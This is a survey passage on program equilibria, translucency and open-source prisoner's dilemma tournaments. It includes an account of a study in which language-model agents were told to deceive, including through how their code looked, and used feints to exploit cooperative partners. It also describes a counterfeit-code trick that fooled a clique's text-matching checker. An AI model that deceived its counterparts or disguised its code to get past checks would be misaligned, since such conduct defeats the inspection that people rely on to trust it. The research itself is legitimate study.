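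If agents could not tell the two kinds apart at all, p and q would be equal. Doing better than chance is not enough, because p must be more than twice q even when nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser, and the ratio must be higher still when constrained maximisers are rarer. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, constrained maximisers need to make up more than a fifth of the population.

The formula leaves out cases where one constrained maximiser recognises another and cooperates, but the other misreads it and defects. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, added this accidental exploitation to the model but still found the argument defective as an account of strategic choice. On this view, the argument may apply only to a single agent entering a population of others who simply follow rules. The formula has a fixed r, but when everyone is choosing a disposition, r depends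 on their choices. A lone constrained maximiser among straightforward ones averages 1 − q, less than the 1 point everyone else gets, so a population of straightforward maximisers is also stable.

Gauthier's argument also depends on agents keeping their disposition when they have to move. The Encyclopedia considers conditional strategies more convincing as designs for agents than as moves within a game. It cites Peter Danielson, who treats such a strategy as an algorithm that defines a kind of player.

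### A decision that might leak

A player who hasn't revealed a general disposition may still fear that a particular decision will become known. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) gives the example of two firms that must each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward, and being sued brings a much larger loss. Each firm discusses its decision privately with its board, but believes that a decision to sue might leak and that the other firm would then sue too.

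If the reward is 1 and the penalty 3, the incentives are the same as in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. A firm that switches from cooperating to suing gains 1 for certain and loses 3 if there is a leak, so it should cooperate if it thinks the chance of a leak is above one third. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might both benefit from spying on each other.

In standard game theory, a player compares moves while holding fixed what it believes the others will do. Halpern and Pass let the belief vary with the move. A player intends to make one move and, for each alternative, has a separate belief about how the others would act if it switched. The player is rational if no alternative, judged by its own belief, looks better than the intended move.

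If every player is rational, each believes that the others would stay rational even if that player switched moves, and so on, then the moves that remain possible are those that survive repeated removal of any move whose best possible payoff is below another move's worst. Both moves survive in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation survives because it can earn as much as 3, while defection can earn as little as 1.

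This requires less than Tennenholtz's model, in which every player knows the others' programs. But it establishes less, because the players' beliefs about leaks don't have to be true. A firm that wrongly expects its decision to leak will cooperate, and a rival that expects no leak can sue it.

### Do people think they are translucent?

Capraro and Halpern (2014) used this idea in *Translucent Players* to explain why people cooperate in one-shot experiments. They considered a player who intends to cooperate and expects the other player to cooperate with probability β. The first player also believes that if he switched to defecting, the other player would notice with probability α and defect in response.

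In the donation game, this player expects βb − c from cooperating. If he defects, he saves the cost, but the chance that the other cooperates falls to (1 − α)β, so he expects (1 − α)βb. Cooperating is at least as good when

αβb ≥ c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperating does at least as well as defecting only if the product of α and β is at least one third. A player with α at 0.5 and β at 0.8 expects 1.4 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting. If β is 0.6, he expects 0.8 from cooperating and 0.9 from defecting, so he should defect. A player who is certain that the other will defect has no reason to cooperate, however visible he thinks his own intentions are.

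Capraro and Halpern compared the model with six patterns from earlier experiments on four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperate more when the benefit is higher and less when the cost is higher, as the condition implies. The model also correctly predicts that group size has opposite effects in two of the games. Larger groups contribute more to a shared pot, because a defector in a larger group expects more people to notice and stop contributing. If each dollar contributed returns 40 cents to every member, cooperation requires αβ to be at least 1/2 in a group of four but only 1/6 in a group of ten. When firms compete on price, larger groups cooperate less, because a firm that keeps its price high earns nothing if any other firm undercuts it.

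The model also fits an experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, in which 63% of people defected when they didn't know the other player's choice and 90% defected when they did. A player who already knows the other's choice can't change it by revealing whether he will cooperate.

Several rival explanations fail to predict at least one of these patterns. One standard model of noisy decision-making implies that people never cooperate more than half the time in a prisoner's dilemma, but cooperation came close to 80% in an experiment where the benefit of cooperating was ten times the cost. A model by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, in which people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, also fits all six.

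The evidence for translucency is indirect. Capraro and Halpern didn't measure α, so their model predicts which way cooperation will change but not by how much. The experiments they discuss were also typically anonymous games played over computers, so players couldn't see signs of guilt in each other's faces. They respond that people bring beliefs from everyday life into the laboratory, where those beliefs are arguably wrong.

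### A score for similarity

A programmer can replace such beliefs with a signal. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies pairs of programs that receive only a number measuring how different they are from each other. A trusted mediator might supply the number, or the programs might be able to detect that they came from the same code base.

In the main example, each programmer chooses a threshold for their program. Each program receives a number equal to the difference between the two thresholds plus random noise, which is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and separately for each program. It cooperates if that number is no higher than its own threshold. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, each program receives 1/4 plus noise, so the first cooperates a quarter of the time and the second half the time.

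If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. Suppose one programmer lowers hers to 0.9. The thresholds now differ by 0.1, so her program cooperates only when the noise is at most 0.8 and defects 20% of the time. The other program defects when the noise is above 0.9, or 10% of the time. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, she gives 0.2 less on average but receives 0.3 less, so she is worse off. Raising her threshold above 1 doesn't help either, because her program already always cooperates and the other would start to defect.

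Her partner defects half as much as she does, which deters her only if the benefit is at least twice the cost. CliqueBot would deter her whenever the benefit exceeds the cost.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, when the benefit is at least twice the cost, any common threshold above 0 and up to 1 is an equilibrium. Two programs with thresholds of 0.5 therefore cooperate half the time, and neither programmer can gain by switching alone. It is also an equilibrium for both programs to always defect. The possible equilibria also depend on the shape of the noise. When the benefit is exactly twice the cost and the noise follows a bell curve, the common threshold can't be above the value where the curve peaks, so the programs cooperate at most half the time.

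Their main theorem is a folk theorem. If an outcome gives each player at least as much as the other player could hold them down to, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. This is true even if the measure can only be 0 or 1. In the proof, the measure is 0 if both programs are the expected ones and 1 otherwise. Each program plays its agreed part when it sees 0 and punishes when it sees 1. This is close to having the mediator run CliqueBot's text comparison.

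Some similarity measures can support very unequal outcomes, but more natural ones rule them out. Oesterheld and colleagues show that in symmetric games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects from the two players' actions, as in the donation game, there is only one equilibrium in which neither player could do better without hurting the other, and it gives both the same payoff. The measure must meet certain conditions, such as never rating another program as more similar to a given program than an exact copy. There is no comparable result for full transparency or repetition.

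A single number is also easier to learn from than a whole program. A neural network that reads another network needs an input at least as large as the network it reads. Oesterheld and colleagues instead trained policies on the similarity score, in a game with a larger space of possible actions, improving each policy in turn against the other. Policies that started out random generally ended up defecting. But when the researchers first trained the policies to cooperate with copies of themselves and to respond selfishly to random policies, pairs of them found equilibria with partial cooperation.

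A programmer who submits a less cooperative program changes the score the other program receives, and so changes what that program does. This gives programmers a reason to cooperate that similarity alone does not. Unlike Hofstadter's superrationality, this reason doesn't depend on a disputed view of rational choice.

### Acting on a belief about the other program

Duclaux and colleagues developed a more general model of partial transparency. Each program receives a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to every program the opponent might be. The belief depends on which program the other programmer submitted, but may not identify it.

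Any program from the ordinary program game can be adapted to use such a belief. The adapted program adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold, which Duclaux and colleagues call its caution. Suppose DupocBot assigns a 50% probability to facing another DupocBot, 30% to CooperateBot and 20% to DefectBot. It would cooperate with the first two, which total 80%, so it cooperates if its caution is 80% but defects if it is 90%.

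If DupocBot has only a belief about its opponent's program, it is no longer protected against exploitation, because its proofs, though still correct, may be about a different program.

If an agent's belief about its opponent is the same whatever program the opponent submits, choosing a program is no different from choosing a move. In the ordinary program game, the belief always identifies the opponent with certainty. Mutual defection is an equilibrium at both of these extremes and everywhere in between.

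### Changes that nobody can see

The kind of information the belief reveals matters more than the amount. Duclaux and colleagues' theorem about lookalike programs applies here. If both programmers can always change their program's move without being detected, and nobody randomises, the equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game.

To prove this, suppose two programs are in equilibrium and one of them cooperates. If its programmer replaces it with a lookalike that defects, the opponent's program receives the same belief as before and makes the same move. The programmer gains, because defecting always yields a higher payoff against a fixed move, so the original pair wasn't an equilibrium.

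A precise signal about an opponent can be useless. Suppose each program learns for certain which company wrote its opponent, but every company can write both cooperative and uncooperative programs. A programmer can then write a program that defects without changing what the opponent learns.

The theorem applies only if every signal is shared by at least two programs that make different moves, so eight programs can have at most four different signals. With more signals, some programs don't share theirs with any program that makes the other move, and other equilibria may become possible.

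### Raising transparency step by step

Duclaux and colleagues tested how much information cooperation needs. They used donation-game payoffs with b = 3 and c = 1 and the same eight programs as in their simulations of full transparency. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average, from 0 if it reveals nothing to 1 if it identifies the opponent. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits of information, so a signal with a transparency of 0.5 supplies an average of 1.5 bits.

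The beliefs come in two versions, and both give the highest probability to the opponent's real program and lower probabilities to programs that differ more from it. The behavioural version measures difference by counting how many of the eight opponents two programs treat differently. The syntactic version counts how many edits would turn one program's code into the other's, relative to its length.

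For each version, they varied transparency in steps of 0.01 and tried several levels of caution. They found all the equilibria for each combination. They also simulated populations that started as random mixes of programs, with higher-payoff programs spreading over time. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution | Behavioural signal | Syntactic signal |
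|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At or above these thresholds, every simulated population reached full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with the behavioural signal, where they kept cycling between programs and both players cooperated in about 20% of games.

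The change at each threshold is abrupt. With caution at 0.8 and the behavioural signal, every equilibrium is mutual defection when transparency is 0.47, but every population cooperates fully when it is 0.48. It follows from the definitions that this depends on how DupocBot treats TitForTatBot, which cooperates with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot.

At 0.47, two TitForTatBots already cooperate with each other. But when DupocBot faces TitForTatBot, it assigns slightly under 80% probability to programs it would cooperate with, so it defects. TitForTatBot assigns about 93% to programs it would cooperate with, so it cooperates and DupocBot exploits it. A programmer facing TitForTatBot would therefore rather submit DupocBot. At 0.48, DupocBot's probability passes 80%, so it cooperates too and the advantage disappears.

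This also shows that avoiding the theorem's condition isn't enough for cooperation. All eight programs behave differently, so any informative behavioural signal leads the opponent to a different belief about each one. Below the threshold, the opponent's belief changes when a programmer switches to a defecting program, but not enough to change the opponent's move.

The clean thresholds depend on the assumption that proofs of an opponent's failed search are too long for DupocBot to find. If DupocBot can find those proofs, high transparency still leads to full cooperation. But at the higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear in ranges of low transparency, with gaps above them where full cooperation is impossible. More information therefore doesn't always help, and Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether there is a general rule.

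### Evidence that changes with behaviour

In the donation game, the same calculation applies to all of these settings. A player saves c each time they defect instead of cooperating, but loses b each time the other player defects in response. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile if each defection leads, on average, to at least c/b defections by the other player. With b = 3 and c = 1, this threshold is one third.

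| What the other player responds to | Fall in the other's cooperation per unit of one's own |
|---|---|
| A signal that stays the same when behaviour changes | 0 |
| A possible leak, as Capraro and Halpern model it | αβ |
| A similarity score with evenly spread noise | 1/2 |
| A disposition, with Gauthier's r = 0.5, p = 0.8 and q = 0.2 | 0.6 |
| The last move, for tit for tat | δ |
| A simulated move, for the ε-grounded FairBot | 1 − ε |
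| The exact text, for CliqueBot | 1 |

The figure for a leak is what the player believes will happen, while the other rows give what the other player or program would actually do.

Past moves work as evidence because a player in a repeated game can't defect without adding a defection to the record. Code works for the same reason, provided that the code shown is the code that runs. Similarity of code is less direct evidence, since two programs can differ by a single word and do opposite things. The syntactic signal supported cooperation among these eight programs, and when caution was 0.7 or less, it did so at lower transparency than the behavioural signal. But a programmer who could submit any program might write one that looks almost exactly like TitForTatBot and always defects.

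## Tournaments between programs that read each other

The Canadian philosopher Peter Danielson held a tournament between programs that read each other, which Howard had only imagined. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), he described "moral robots" that outdid amoral competitors in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Programmers have since held several such contests online, and in 2025 researchers had language models write the programs.

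### Danielson's Prolog players

Danielson wrote his players in Prolog, a language in which programs consist of logical rules. Philipps (1994) explains in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* that two players met only once, but each knew the other's strategy and could predict its move.

One of the players was Gauthier's conditional cooperator, which cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it. Danielson saw no reason to cooperate with players who cooperate unconditionally, so he added a reciprocal cooperator, which cooperates only with players whose cooperation depends on its own. PrudentBot was later designed to do much the same thing. Philipps compares the conditional cooperator to a merchant who always sells at a fair price, and the reciprocal cooperator to one who does so only if the customer bargains.

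Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a "moral monster". Danielson replied that, in a population, conditional cooperators help unconditional cooperators survive, and defectors then survive by exploiting the unconditional cooperators.

With the payoffs Philipps uses, which are 3, 2, 1 and 0, defection spreads in a population where half the programs cooperate unconditionally, a quarter cooperate conditionally and a quarter always defect. The defectors average 2 points and the conditional cooperators 1.75. If reciprocal cooperators replace the conditional ones, they average 2.25 and the defectors still average 2. The reciprocal cooperators gain by exploiting the unconditional cooperators, whose average falls from 1.5 to 1.

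Philipps thought the argument failed as morality when applied to real people instead of abstract players, because it amounts to getting rid of careless people to starve those who prey on them. Danielson's later players could also copy parts of each other's strategies. In a review of *Modeling Rationality, Morality and Evolution*, Orr considered this an important improvement on simply letting the weaker strategies die out.

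### One round in Scheme

In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a tournament on the forum LessWrong with a prize of half a bitcoin. Each entry was a Scheme function that received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to choose a move. Every program played every other program once. A program that crashed or ran out of time got the payoff for cooperating, while its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector.

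Mennen's report, *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, lists 21 entries. The top three ignored their opponents' code and moved at random. A reader then repeated the tournament 100 times and got a different ranking.

| Entry | What it did | Score | Average over 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | Chose at random, half and half | 38 | 32.03 |
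| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Chose at random, half and half | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | Defected every time, in practice | 34 | 36.15 |
| Quinn | Cooperated with CooperateBots and defected against the rest | 33 | 37.08 |
| Three CooperateBots | Always cooperated | 24, 26 and 28 | 26.1 |
| SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot | Looked for particular words | 20 | 24.24 |

Luck affected the results of the single run. Sy's program defected in 19 of its 20 games, and the chance of it defecting that often was about 7%. The three CooperateBots behaved identically but finished up to four points apart.

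The repeats are better evidence, and they favour defection. Several entrants had discussed cooperating with any program that would cooperate with CooperateBot, and Mennen's sample entry did so. Quinn's program came first by passing this test and then defecting against the program that ran it. It also waited nine seconds before defecting, so any opponent that simulated it twice, as HonoreDB's entry did, exceeded the ten-second limit and scored 0 instead of 1.

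selbram's program was meant to check that its opponent was seriously simulating it, then copy the opponent's simulated move. No opponent passed the check, but the program did well anyway because many programs cooperated with it. All but two of those would also have cooperated with DefectBot.

SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot cooperated with selbram's program because selbram's code contained the word "quine", the name for a program that prints its own text. The bot would also have cooperated with DefectBot, because DefectBot's code didn't contain "quine", "eval" or "thread". Selbram's program may be the one Oesterheld remembered as the winner of an early tournament.

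A more careful program, a variation on PrudentBot by an entrant called nshepperd, crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran code itself. Another entrant submitted a CooperateBot, partly because he didn't know Scheme well enough to write what he wanted and partly because CooperateBot had done well when he simulated it against the strategies under discussion.

One reader thought the ambitious entrants had focused on tricking each other and neglected the simple programs that made up much of the field. An entrant with one of the better programs mostly agreed, but added that trying to trick the complex programs sometimes had the side effect of not exploiting the simple ones.

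If all 21 programs had cooperated, each would have scored 40, but none reached that score, even in the repeats. This is weak evidence about whether cooperation between well-written programs is stable, because hardly any of the entries could reliably recognise a conditional cooperator.

### Running the opponent without reading it

A LessWrong user called tetronian2 organised a successor in 2014 with considerably different rules. Programs were written in Haskell and played 100 rounds against each opponent. They could run each other but not read each other's code, and the penalty for running out of time was smaller.

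Eleven programs entered, and the lower scorers dropped out after each stage. In 963 of 1,000 runs, the same three programs cooperated throughout the final and tied. All three used simulation to check whether the opponent would punish a defection, then cooperated if it would and defected otherwise. The most elaborate entry, Pip, was almost 500 lines long and sorted opponents into types such as "Extortionist". It never survived the first stage, and it defected against a copy of itself.

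Everyone knew that round 100 was the last, which should have undermined cooperation. Programs can get around this by simulating their opponents. For example, a program might cooperate until somebody defects and then defect for good. In round 98, it would also simulate what its opponent would do in rounds 99 and 100 if both kept cooperating, and it would defect immediately if the simulation showed a defection.

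With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an opponent that plans to defect only in round 100 gets at most 3 points from the last three rounds, because the program defects in all of them. The opponent would get 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 by defecting in round 98 and 9 by cooperating throughout. The simulations also always end, because the program runs none in the last two rounds.

Some entries left this gap open. A program called TatForTit won 32 of the runs by defecting just before the end, while its opponent was still cooperating.

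### JavaScript in 240 characters

Isaac King ran a larger tournament on the prediction site Manifold, where users bet play money on the result. The rules and scores are in Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*. Each program received its opponent's code, identification number and history of moves, and could run any code. Each pair of programs played between 1 and 100 games, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and King averaged the points over the games in each match.

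A program that returned an error or took more than a second was disqualified from the entire tournament. King received 62 submissions and removed eight before starting, mostly for changing variables outside their own code. Twelve more failed during play, eight of them because of syntax errors. One failed because it simulated an opponent, which stayed in the tournament and finished with 66 points.

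| Place out of 42 | Program | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multicore's simulator | 85.5 |
| 2 | Benjamin Cosman's list of prepared responses | 80.0 |
| 3 | Daniel Filan's program, apparently also with prepared responses | 76.7 |
| 10 | Tit for tat | 66.2 |
| 26 | DefectBot | 57.0 |
| 42 | CooperateBot | 42.3 |

Universal cooperation would have given every program 84 points, and only Multicore's program scored higher. It simulated its opponent's next move, and then the two moves after that if Multicore's program defected twice. If the simulated moves were "cooperate, defect, defect", the opponent was cooperative but would retaliate, so Multicore's program played tit for tat. Otherwise it defected, except against itself.

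This kind of test is much easier to set up in a repeated game than in a one-shot game, because the opponent's input includes a history, which a simulator can make up. TESTER, by contrast, had to actually defect.

Multicore's rule would also have exploited tit for two tats by defecting on every other move, as TESTER did. Tit for two tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so the rule would defect once and then cooperate to avoid retaliation.

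Some entries tried to detect simulation by looking for the name of the function King had supplied for running code. Multicore got around this check by fitting a replacement for that function into the 240 characters, so simulated opponents found no sign of the simulation.

The programs in second and third place did much less analysis. Most entries were public before the deadline, so a programmer could work out a good response to each and store it under the opponent's number. This is a sensible approach against known opponents, but the stored responses don't help against an unfamiliar program.

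Manifold also hosted a second tournament, in which King no longer disqualified programs that failed but gave them no points for that game. Multicore found that the new function for simulating opponents often timed out, even when simple programs had 200 milliseconds to answer.

### Helpers and a counterfeit clone

In 2004, the Southampton team's programs needed a sequence of opening moves to recognise each other. Entrants that can read code or identification numbers can do this more easily. In the first Manifold tournament, four programs by other people cooperated with Multicore's program while treating most opponents worse, and Cosman had two such helpers. Multicore had not asked for the help. An entrant called roma had noticed that backing a strong program and betting on it would make more money than trying to win. Multicore calculated that the top five would have finished in the same order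 without their helpers.

King asked entrants in the second tournament not to collude privately. He had no way of enforcing this.

Helpers and recognition played a larger part in *The Darwin Game* (2020), another LessWrong contest, which used a different game from the prisoner's dilemma. In each turn, two programs each named a number from 0 to 5. If the total was at most 5, each earned the number it had named. Otherwise, neither earned anything. Programs could read their opponents' source code, and those that scored well got more copies in the next round.

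Several entrants formed a clique whose cooperation depended on a shared block of code. The block checked whether an opponent's program also contained it, and cooperated if so. Each member could add private code for later rounds, when the clique would break up. This was a version of CliqueBot that allowed its members' programs to differ.

Multicore joined the clique and spent more than eight hours looking for a way around it. Multicore took the shared block and replaced its line breaks, from the first comment onwards, with an obscure control character. The clique's checker treated that character as a line break, so the block looked genuine. Python ignores everything from a comment sign to the end of the line, and it didn't treat the character as a line break, so it skipped the rest of the block as one long comment and ran Multicore's own program instead.

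Multicore had also persuaded two people without time for a proper entry to submit helpers. The program simulated only opponents whose code contained no more than two opening brackets, since a longer program might contain something that would crash a simulator. Only the two helpers qualified.

According to the concluding post of *The Darwin Game*, Multicore's program eliminated every other entry. The clique's honest members had been eliminated before round 90, when they had planned to turn on each other. The runner-up was apparently Insub's short program, which tried random moves until it and its opponent were splitting the points efficiently, then maintained that split.

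The counterfeit succeeded even though the code on display was the code that ran. Checking for matching text, which sounds much easier than analysing a program, is reliable only if the checker reads the text the same way as the computer that will run it.

### How far the scores can be trusted

These tournaments provide weaker evidence about Axelrod's four properties than the repeated-game tournaments do. They had 21, 11 and 42 working programs, while Axelrod's second tournament had 63 and recent repeated-game tournaments have had hundreds. Many entrants were new to the programming language, while those in Axelrod's second tournament could learn from a detailed analysis of his first. With play money or half a bitcoin at stake, few people would spend weeks on an entry, and some entrants weren't trying to win.

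The evidence is strongest for retaliation. CooperateBots finished near the bottom in 2013 and last on Manifold, and the winners in 2014 and on Manifold cooperated mainly with opponents that would punish them for defecting. Nice programs also did well on Manifold, where grim trigger and tit for tat generally finished above the DefectBots. But those programs met repeatedly, so this mostly confirms what Axelrod had found. In the one-shot tournament of 2013, programs that nearly always defected had the best average scores.

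These tournaments provide almost no evidence about forgiveness, since none of the organisers added errors. On Manifold, clarity helped a program that rewarded cooperation and hurt one that didn't retaliate, because publishing a program let opponents prepare a response to it.

### Programs written by language models

Poor programming is less of an obstacle if a language model writes the code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, whose benchmark tested how well models read strategies, also had Kimi K2, an open-weight model, write and revise programs.

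Two agents played ten "meta-rounds". In each, both agents described a strategy in words and then wrote it as a Python program, and the two programs played a ten-round game against each other. The programs received each other's current code while they played. Before writing its next program, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran every pairing ten times.

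They gave each agent one of three objectives: to maximise its payoff and nothing else, to maximise its payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to use deception wherever it helped, including in how its code looked.

The agents played both the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the other player takes one. Cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone. Tit for tat is widely described online, but a model has to find its own way to reciprocate on a grid.

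All three kinds of agent scored best when their partner had the cooperative objective. The payoff maximisers and the agents told to deceive exploited cooperative agents, but only moderately. Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers were strongest, while the results in the prisoner's dilemma varied with the pairing.

Another model, GPT-4o, classified what each new program was doing. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponent's last program, and sometimes copied parts of it. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints to any extent. The payoff maximisers mixed defence and exploitation. One deceptive agent's Coin Game program listed its possible moves, predicted a greedy reply to each and chose the move with the best resulting score.

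Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner traced how each program used its opponent's text and found that this use peaked in the first meta-round, then dropped sharply. By then the agents had seen an earlier version of the opponent's program and could build their response into their own next program. From the second meta-round on, only 9.9% of the responses had no visible connection to the opponent's previous program.

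In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler as agents stopped analysing code and settled on variants of tit for tat. In the Coin Game, the programs became more complex until just before the end.

This design combines transparency with two kinds of repetition. A program can punish a defection it finds in its opponent's code, or punish a defection in the next of the ten rounds, and its author can punish one in the next meta-round. The results therefore can't show that transparency alone would have produced the same cooperation. If anything, the return to tit for tat suggests that the agents relied on past moves once they had some. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention an earlier experiment by Hutter in which reinforcement learners that were transparent to each other did not end up cooperating.

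Finally, they used the average payoffs to model a population in which a type becomes more common when it earns more than average. In the Coin Game, the payoff maximisers took over from every starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these outcomes approximate program equilibria. The approximation is loose because the model compares each type only with the other two, not with every program someone might submit.
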